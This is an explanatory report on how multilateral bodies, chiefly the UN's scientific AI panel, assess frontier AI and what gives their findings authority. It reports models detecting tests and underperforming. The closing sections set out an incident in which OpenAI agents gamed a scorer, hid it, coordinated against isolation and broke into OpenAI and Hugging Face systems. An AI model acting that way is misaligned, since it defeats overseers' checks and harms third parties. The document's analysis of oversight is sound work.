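# How International Institutions Evaluate Advanced AI, and What Gives Their Judgements Authority

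## What does it mean for an international body to evaluate AI?

In international evaluation of AI, bodies that several states create or run together try to judge what advanced AI systems can do and how safe they are. These bodies are called multilateral institutions, and examples include the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The AI systems in question are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Dickinson's *AI explained*, written for the UN's news service, reports that these companies also carry out many of the safety assessments. Governments and the public therefore learn about a new model's dangers largely from the company that sells it.

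The release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 shows the difficulty. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, from the American developer OpenAI. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It also stated that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to speed up the development of later models by doing AI research.

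A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which extra safeguards or consultation should begin. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A verdict of "below High" therefore determines what OpenAI must do next under its own rules. Such verdicts also go out of date quickly. Four months later, OpenAI found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does meet the High threshold for self-improvement, while its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

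The July claim compared a score with a threshold, and OpenAI produced both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. The model had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, and OpenAI measured its error, so a lower score means a better prediction. The threshold was 9.40, and Astra scored 13.13, which put it on the safe side. OpenAI describes setting the threshold as difficult, and relied on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Anyone outside the company who wants to confirm the result has to check whether 13.13 is correct and whether 9.40 is a sensible threshold.

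Self-improvement is even harder to check from outside, because some of the tests use material that only OpenAI has. In one, the model has to find bugs in the company's internal research experiments, and in another it has to write fast code for the company's own chips. An outsider could more easily repeat a third test, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but both are internal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated GPT-5.6 before the full launch, under a voluntary arrangement that grew out of worries about cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*. For its later Astra model, OpenAI promised to ask government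 agencies and independent safety organisations to test cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI, take part at its invitation or work for its home government, and none is an international body.

### Assessment, evaluation and verification

People use "evaluate" for at least three different jobs, and a body that is good at one may be unable to do the others.

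In a scientific assessment, experts review existing evidence and report what researchers know, dispute and do not know, without running new tests. The clearest example is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The Report found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. This gives a minister reason to treat a "below threshold" verdict with some caution. But the Report cannot show whether GPT-5.6 deserved its verdict, because it was published in February 2026, five months before the model's release. A more basic limit is that reviewers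 depend on existing evidence, and for some questions the main evidence comes from developers. For example, the Report's account of AI use in real cyberattacks draws on security analyses by AI companies.

A capability evaluation tests an AI system directly to find out what it can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, evaluated GPT-6 Astra this way. OpenAI supplied pre-release versions of the model, including one without the usual refusals on biology, and SecureBio measured capabilities with the production safeguards switched off. On a virology test, Astra correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Ordinary customers could not have run this test because they don't have access to the model in that state.

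Evaluators who test a system directly can still disagree. For GPT-6.2 Astra, by thezvi's reading, OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress over the previous model. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The results may also differ because the tests measure different skills. Either way, a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have formed a different view of the model.

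Verification means checking that a specific statement by a company or state is true, using evidence that the party does not fully control. The standard example is nuclear energy, where a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, measure and take samples, and the agency's seals and cameras keep a record between visits. For GPT-5.6, verification would mean establishing, for example, whether the model OpenAI tested is the model it released, and whether the published scores cover all the runs.

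Two disclosures about GPT-6 Astra show that these worries are well founded. Nineteen days after publishing its results, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of an error in the evaluation's setup. It also retired a protein-binding test, in part because some interim versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting both problems. But outsiders know about them only because the company chose to publish them, and finding the second required reading the model's transcripts, which the company holds.

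The difference between scientific assessment, evaluation and verification matters when reading political proposals. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The UN currently has a body only for scientific assessment. To add evaluation, it would need engineers, computing power and access to models. Verification would require still more, but without it an evaluator has to trust that the copy it received is the real model. Verification alone could confirm that a company followed its test plan exactly, even if the plan was poor.

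### Mandate, authority and legitimacy

An international body usually starts with a mandate, the task and powers that states have formally given it. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) uses a classic definition of multilateralism, the coordination of three or more states under general principles of conduct. He argues that states still make the decisive choices about AI in multilateral forums, even where companies and civil society take part. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel's mandate is limited. It does not oblige companies to hand over models, and Dickinson describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

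States can also refuse to give any mandate. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). That refusal matters more than most because many of the leading developers are American.

Legal authority is a right to require something, such as access to a model, that others must respect. Two episodes from the summer of 2026, both reported by IBTimes UK, show the difference between a legal order and voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models went offline, and access returned on 1 July after the department lifted the controls. OpenAI's dealings with the same government over GPT-5.6 involved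 no legal requirement. The company chose to delay the model's wider release by about two weeks, and a White House official said of the launch that "no such permission is required or granted".

A body has epistemic authority when others accept its findings because they think it knows the subject. The Commerce Department's order bound Anthropic whether or not anyone thought the department understood the models. But the Panel can compel nobody, so its reports have influence only as far as readers believe that its members are competent and honest.

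People often switch between two senses of legitimacy when they argue about international bodies. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has a right to have its judgements respected, for example because it follows fair procedures and answers to the people its decisions affect. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if an audience believes that it has this right. Surveys can measure that belief, but whether the body has the right must be settled by argument. If a few wealthy states set up an excellent testing body, their own citizens might trust it completely. But Natorski notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant international work on AI governance, and Dickinson notes that many developing countries depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit. People in those countries could fairly ask why they should defer to a body in which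 they have no voice, however good its tests are.

An endorsement is a body's public statement that a claim, system or finding is sound. It is narrower than it may seem from news coverage. A panel that publishes a report on AI risks has not endorsed the models it discusses, and citing an outside test does not give a company the tester's endorsement.

### The main bodies

The table lists the bodies that come up most often, which differ in kind. The *International AI Safety Report* is a publication that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the two standards organisations are made up of national standards bodies.

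| Body | What it does | Does it test models? |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Reviews evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for UN member states | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Links government AI evaluation institutes and helps them align their methods | Yes, in joint exercises that member institutes run |
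| OECD | Maintains AI principles agreed by governments; gathers data on policies and incidents | No |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act | It has the legal power to do so |
| International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) | Publish voluntary technical and management standards | No; separate firms certify compliance |
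| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Promotes its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and helps states assess their readiness | No |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency | Develops technical standards and hosts the AI for Good summits | Not frontier models |

The European Union is regional and has only 27 members, but it belongs in a comparison with UN agencies because of its law. Natorski calls the EU AI Act the first legally binding international regulation of AI. The other bodies in the table rely on consent, so a company can decline to take part in a joint test or follow an ISO standard without breaking any of their rules. The EU's AI Office can demand information and access from any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its experience is therefore the best available evidence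 of what an evaluator can learn with legal authority that it could not learn by invitation. It is doubtful how far that experience applies to a global body, because the EU has its own courts and a market that developers do not want to lose, and a new UN institution would start with neither.

### Timeline

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is a voluntary agreement between governments, companies and civil society groups. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives its formal title as the "Paris call for AI safety and security". It is separate from the general statement on inclusive AI that leaders issued at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

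- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- November 2024: first meeting of the Network, under an earlier name
- January 2025: first *International AI Safety Report*
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly establishes the Panel
- February 2026: appointment of the Panel's members; second *International AI Safety Report*; AI Impact Summit, India
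- 6 July 2026: opening of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- 21 September 2026: Call for Control of Frontier AI Models; the Panel's first thematic brief
- 23 September 2026: UN Security Council high-level meeting on AI
- 9 November 2026: Paris Declaration

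## How does the UN's scientific panel reach its findings?

The Panel's 40 members read existing research and write down what they can agree it shows. Their instructions come from resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution followed the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement in which states committed to creating such a body.

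The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Panel supplies the evidence, and governments at the Dialogue are meant to work out how to respond.

### Choosing the members

No member of the Panel represents a government. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria, then recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Governments may nominate candidates, whom the Secretary-General must consider, but no government has a right to a seat. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three-year terms.

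When considering candidates, the Secretary-General must weigh expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions and between men and women. No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must continue to disclose them after appointment.

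The nationality limit shapes the Panel a good deal. Its members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, but its nationals hold 5% of the seats. A panel chosen purely for experience of building frontier models would look very different. The limit also brings in members who know how AI performs in places where developers rarely test it. In one of the report's examples, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that no English-language test would catch.

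The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

### Drafting and sign-off

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In about three months, its members held one three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch that the writing took about a month and a half.

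Bengio and Ressa explained the Panel's method to governments on 19 June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups on topics from the science of AI to child safety, and each member ranked the groups by how much they could contribute to each. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly. At the in-person plenary in Madrid in April, the members added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Staff from the UN's university helped draft and edit the text, and answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

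The resolution contains no voting rule, so the members had to decide how to settle disagreements. Their standard is "broad consensus", which means that members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a statement held up the whole report. They agreed on a final sign-off, in which each member reads the complete text and accepts or rejects it. The report would record any rejection at the end, but one member's rejection could not stop publication. Bengio told the governments at the June briefing that nobody had used this option for the preliminary report.

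This way of working produces cautious text. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, among others, accepted the Panel's statement that no scientific guarantee exists that AI agents will obey instructions, so readers have less reason to suspect that the warning serves one country's interests.

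But the phrase is too strong, for two reasons. First, a few weeks later Ressa described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on", whereas Bengio had told the Assembly that members sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. The Panel has not said how many members are "sufficient", so readers cannot tell whether 40 members or 25 supported a given finding. Second, agreement among experts does not establish a minimum size for a risk. The same negotiation presumably also removed contested claims about AI's benefits, which would make the report a minimum account of the benefits as much as of the risks.

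The haste also led to some inconsistencies. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, starts from 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. This slip is harmless in itself, but many ministers will read only the summary, and outside review would probably have caught it. The Panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and Bengio said the Panel might set up a consultation mechanism later.

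### What the Dialogue did with the report

The Panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first Dialogue. The programme listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set aside one hour for the presentation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries took part in the two-day Dialogue, along with more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and research.

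Bengio told the delegates that the report made no specific policy recommendations and that this would be their role. He then went further than the report, saying that in his own opinion commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the direction of AI, and "this path is seriously dangerous" (transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). A delegate who remembers only that the Panel's co-chair called the path dangerous may attribute that judgement to the Panel, although its 40 members never signed it.

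The governments did not vote on the report, and the resolution gives them no procedure for accepting, rejecting or amending its findings. The Dialogue's output was a summary by its own two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
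- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

All four have counterparts in the Panel's report. None covers who should test frontier models or what to do about systems that may not obey instructions, although the Panel's warnings on both were among its sharpest. One likely reason is that most of the governments present have no frontier developer to supervise. At the June briefing, the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, had asked mainly about access to technology, financing and technology transfer.

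The 2027 Dialogue could produce something firmer, because its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. It will meet in New York on 3–4 May, with the Panel's next annual report as an input, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The Panel's members therefore know that governments have a great deal of control over its survival, even though they have none over its wording.

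### Limits of the mandate

The Panel runs no tests, so where developers hold the evidence it has to rely on what they publish. Its report discusses at length the hacking abilities of Mythos, the Anthropic model that the US government restricted in June. It describes, for example, a 27-year-old flaw that a model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The sources cited for this passage include Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which used the model to find bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's account provides some corroboration, since its engineers had to fix the bugs, but the Panel could not check the claims by running Mythos itself.

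The Panel must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, given that the US government had just restored access to Mythos and another Anthropic model. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He argued that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the facts. A panel that recommended policies would soon become politicised. Ressa added that the restriction makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

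Governments have pressed the Panel both to recommend policies and to avoid doing so. The Group of 77 asked in June whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, which had just aligned itself with the Group's statement, urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and warned it against "policy prescription".

The members did not always follow the rule against recommending policy. They write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a policy recommendation. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may well be right, but the panel is itself a UN body. Some of this is hard to avoid, because choosing which problems are relevant to policy already requires a view about policy. The rule probably mainly keeps out specific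 proposals on which governments are divided, such as a testing body with named powers.

The resolution limits the Panel to "the non-military domain", so its members did not address military uses of AI or lethal autonomous weapons. They also excluded the malicious use of chemical and biological technology to the extent that it concerns the military. This boundary is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a model can use the same skill to find flaws in hospital software and in an air-defence network. The report does not cover war because states excluded the subject before the Panel had looked at any evidence, so the omission does not imply that the military risks are small.

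### The Panel's findings on evaluation

The Panel concludes that assurance of safety for frontier AI "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment. Companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own products. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model, with no standard evaluation or external verification.

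Better access would not be enough, because the tests have problems of their own:

- *Memorised answers.* If a model has seen a test's solutions during training, a high score does not show that it could solve similar problems. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason.
- *Tests that are too easy.* Once the leading models all score close to 100%, the test can no longer tell a very capable model from an even better one.
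- *Models that recognise a test.* A model may detect that it is under evaluation and perform worse on purpose, so that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed.
- *Agents.* An AI agent uses tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Methods for testing such systems are immature, and several agents together can fail in ways that tests of a single agent do not reveal.

The Panel describes three responses. Evaluators can replace quizzes with working environments in which the model has to complete a task, though these cost much more to build. They can look inside the model, for instance by training a second program on its internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. And they can track what happens after release, through incident reports and usage data. The second method requires access that the developer has to grant, so an international evaluator who can only send a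 closed model questions, as an ordinary customer does, cannot use it. The question of who could compel a developer to grant that access lies outside the Panel's mandate.

Some of these findings rest on stronger evidence than others. Developers set their own thresholds, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and anyone can check this in the companies' safety frameworks. The evidence that models deceive their evaluators comes largely from laboratory experiments, and it is harder to establish how often deception happens in ordinary use. The Panel mentions laboratory settings in its summary but gives no scale for comparing the strength of the evidence behind the two findings.

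It also reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Relying on the developer's results is a poor substitute for their own assessment, because models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A government in East Africa that fully trusts a Californian company's tests still does not know how the model behaves in Tigrinya or how it would handle a mobile money scam.

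### How quickly the figures age

The report's data run to May 2026. By the launch on 1 July, Ressa said, May already felt "like a while ago".

Two of the headline figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. The best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or more than two percentage points a month. If that pace continued, a speech quoting the Panel's 45% six months later would understate the best score by more than ten points.

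The other benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. The best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Later news about FrontierMath mostly concerns Tier 4, a separate and harder set. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. It is fairer to compare this score with the best Tier 4 score when that tier launched in July 2025, which was about 5%, than with the Panel's 88%, which comes from different questions. A minister who read the report in July and assumed that the hardest problems would remain unsolved for some years would have been wrong within about two months.

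The Panel's findings about institutions should last longer than its benchmark figures. It takes years to build a national testing institute, so "most countries cannot assess frontier models" will probably still be true when the next annual report appears. Between reports, the Panel can publish thematic briefs, the first of which it issued in September. These help it keep up with events, but a brief every few months will not keep a table of scores current. The Panel might do better to use benchmark figures to illustrate the pace of progress and focus on findings that change slowly.

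### Two other procedures

Journalists and diplomats often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the Panel in subject. The three procedures differ mostly in who makes the final decision about the findings.

| | The Panel | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
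| Who writes | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Experts whom governments and organisations nominate and a bureau of experts selects | A large writing group under Bengio, with advisers whom countries and international organisations nominate |
| Who has the final say | The members, by broad consensus | Governments approve the summary line by line; scientists write the chapters | The chair and the writers |
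| How it expresses uncertainty | Ordinary prose and a list of evidence gaps | Standard terms for likelihood and confidence | Ordinary prose |
| Pace | Yearly, plus briefs | Six full assessments in 37 years | Two editions in about 13 months |

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how IPCC authors work in three groups and aim for reasoned agreement without voting. Drafts go through several rounds of external review. Where the authors cannot agree, they use fixed terms tied to numbers, so they do not have to settle on the mildest wording. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. At the end, government delegates approve the wording of the summary for policymakers line by line, with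 the scientists present to check that it still matches the chapters.

The approval session is slow and gives every government a chance to soften sentences it dislikes. At the July launch, Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. In return, the IPCC gets commitment from governments, because one that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it the following year as the opinion of academics. Bommasani notes that the assessments have been closely tied to climate agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The value of this commitment is open to dispute. An AFP reporter told Bengio and Ressa that the IPCC had spent its early decades explaining the science and that "it didn't work".

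Governments nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* but do not approve its text. The writers can also use research that has not yet been peer reviewed. They judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. Both features save a lot of time in a field where results often appear first as preprints or company reports. They also let the writers be candid, because they can include a disputed finding without bargaining over it with 39 colleagues or 190 governments. However, the report relies heavily on the judgement of one chair and the team around him, and a government that dislikes a conclusion can simply ignore it, since no government agreed to the text.

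The Panel falls between the Safety Report and the IPCC. It is about as quick as the Safety Report and also keeps governments away from the text. Its members come from a wider range of countries and disciplines than a typical group of AI researchers, which should make its findings harder to dismiss as the opinion of one group. That breadth also makes the findings somewhat less candid, because it pulls them towards the centre. Governments are much less committed to the Panel's findings than to the IPCC's, since the Assembly created the Panel but has approved none of its findings.

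Giving up line-by-line approval seems right for AI, because benchmark scores move by several points a month and a summary that took a year longer would describe models that nobody uses any more. But the Panel could still adopt the IPCC's confidence terms, which do not depend on government approval. It writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader cannot tell whether "may" means one chance in three or one in a thousand, or whether the members had any shared estimate. Many AI risks would probably be rated "low confidence" because the evidence is thin, but that rating would be useful to readers, and it would let the members keep a contested finding in the report while being open about its uncertainty.

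Before the Panel existed, Bommasani argued that AI had a good process for synthesising evidence, the Safety Report, but none for forming a scientific consensus. He wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to take on that job, partly because so many researchers attend it. NeurIPS received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. The Panel fills some of this gap, but agreement among its 40 appointed experts is weaker evidence about the state of the field than agreement reached through open debate among thousands of researchers.

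The two AI reports also overlap more than their titles suggest. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times, and its bibliography lists the 2026 edition twice. It cites the report for some of its central points, including the dependence on developer goodwill and the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act before the evidence is available or risk acting too late. Such citation is normal for a body that synthesises research, and the points still needed broad agreement among the Panel's 40 members, of whom Bengio is one. But when both reports make the same claim, a government should treat the Panel's version as a review of the Safety Report's claim by a broader group of experts, and look to the underlying studies for independent confirmation.

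## How did the panel assess the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, covers one event rather than a whole field of research. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks cheated on a test, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. The known damage was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

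Some commentators blamed OpenAI's training for the incident, which they thought had produced agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. Others thought OpenAI had run a risky test with poor security. A government that blames the training might want new rules on how companies train agents, while one that blames the security could mostly enforce existing rules on security and liability.

### Where the evidence came from

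The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and wider research for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, according to its summary of the brief. The Panel mentions no logs, interviews or site visits of its own.

Outsiders learned from OpenAI when the incident really began. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In early August, the company added at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had spent weeks exploiting OpenAI's own testing infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

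The outside evidence comes mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

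METR set out to answer seven specific questions, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover. Much of the incident therefore fell outside their work.

| Part of the incident | Who described it from their own records | Did METR examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in training from May to 25 June | OpenAI | No |
| Lead-up to the attack, 26 June to 6 July | OpenAI | Briefly |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 7 to 13 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes |
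| Later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes | OpenAI | No |

The brief covers more than METR did. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a Global Issues reprint of a UN News article, gives the brief's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which match METR's. It also mentions that the activity spread to an OpenAI research cluster. The Panel probably had only OpenAI's account of that spread.

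OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. More unusually, METR admits that it worried the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

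The Panel's main sources also depend on one another. METR's data came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, though METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Only Hugging Face had records that OpenAI did not hold, and those covered its own side of the break-in. The sources are still fairly good evidence for what the Panel reports, because OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrassed it. The larger risk is that they leave out something important, and the Panel had no way to look for it.

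### Three conditions at once

The Panel's main inference is that three conditions for losing control of an AI system occurred together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Co-chair Bengio described the incident this way in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), and stressed that it had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory".

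The argument depends on the brief's distinction between mistakes and misalignment, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system will do this less often. A misaligned system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Greater competence does not fix this and can make it worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

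METR's findings fit the description of misalignment better. The agents worked for days on ways to fool the program that scored their test, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. Random errors would not form such a consistent pattern. The agents were also clearly capable, since together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The Panel found that the environment failed "in several layers at once", including monitoring and response.

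The Panel defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. OpenAI stopped these agents, so the Panel presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control rather than an example of it. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe case, and notes that experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. But it does not treat the lack of an estimate as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

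### Was it mainly a security failure?

In its press release, the Panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern" that today's training methods may give agents their own goals, and that such agents may "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they do.

Several outsiders put more weight on security. Recorded Future, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, points out that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. But he also expects people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point", because models are now powerful enough for a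 failed test to affect real systems.

These views are compatible with the Panel's inference, since all three conditions were probably necessary for the breach. If security had been better, the agents might have tried to cheat and failed. The weak security would have done no harm that week if the agents had given up when they had no legitimate way to finish. Arguing about which condition was the real cause is therefore less useful to a government than knowing which remedies will keep working as agents become more capable.

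The Panel writes in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but the incident supports this less than the release implies. If OpenAI overlooked basic practices, the incident shows that capable agents can get past weak safeguards, but it is poor evidence of how they would fare against strong ones. The Panel needs the wider research on agents to support its broader claim. The release would have been clearer if it had said how much of the conclusion came from that research and how much from the events of the summer.

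The sharpest criticism came from *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), which argues that the system did what its developer had built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few norms, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible, which supports this argument.

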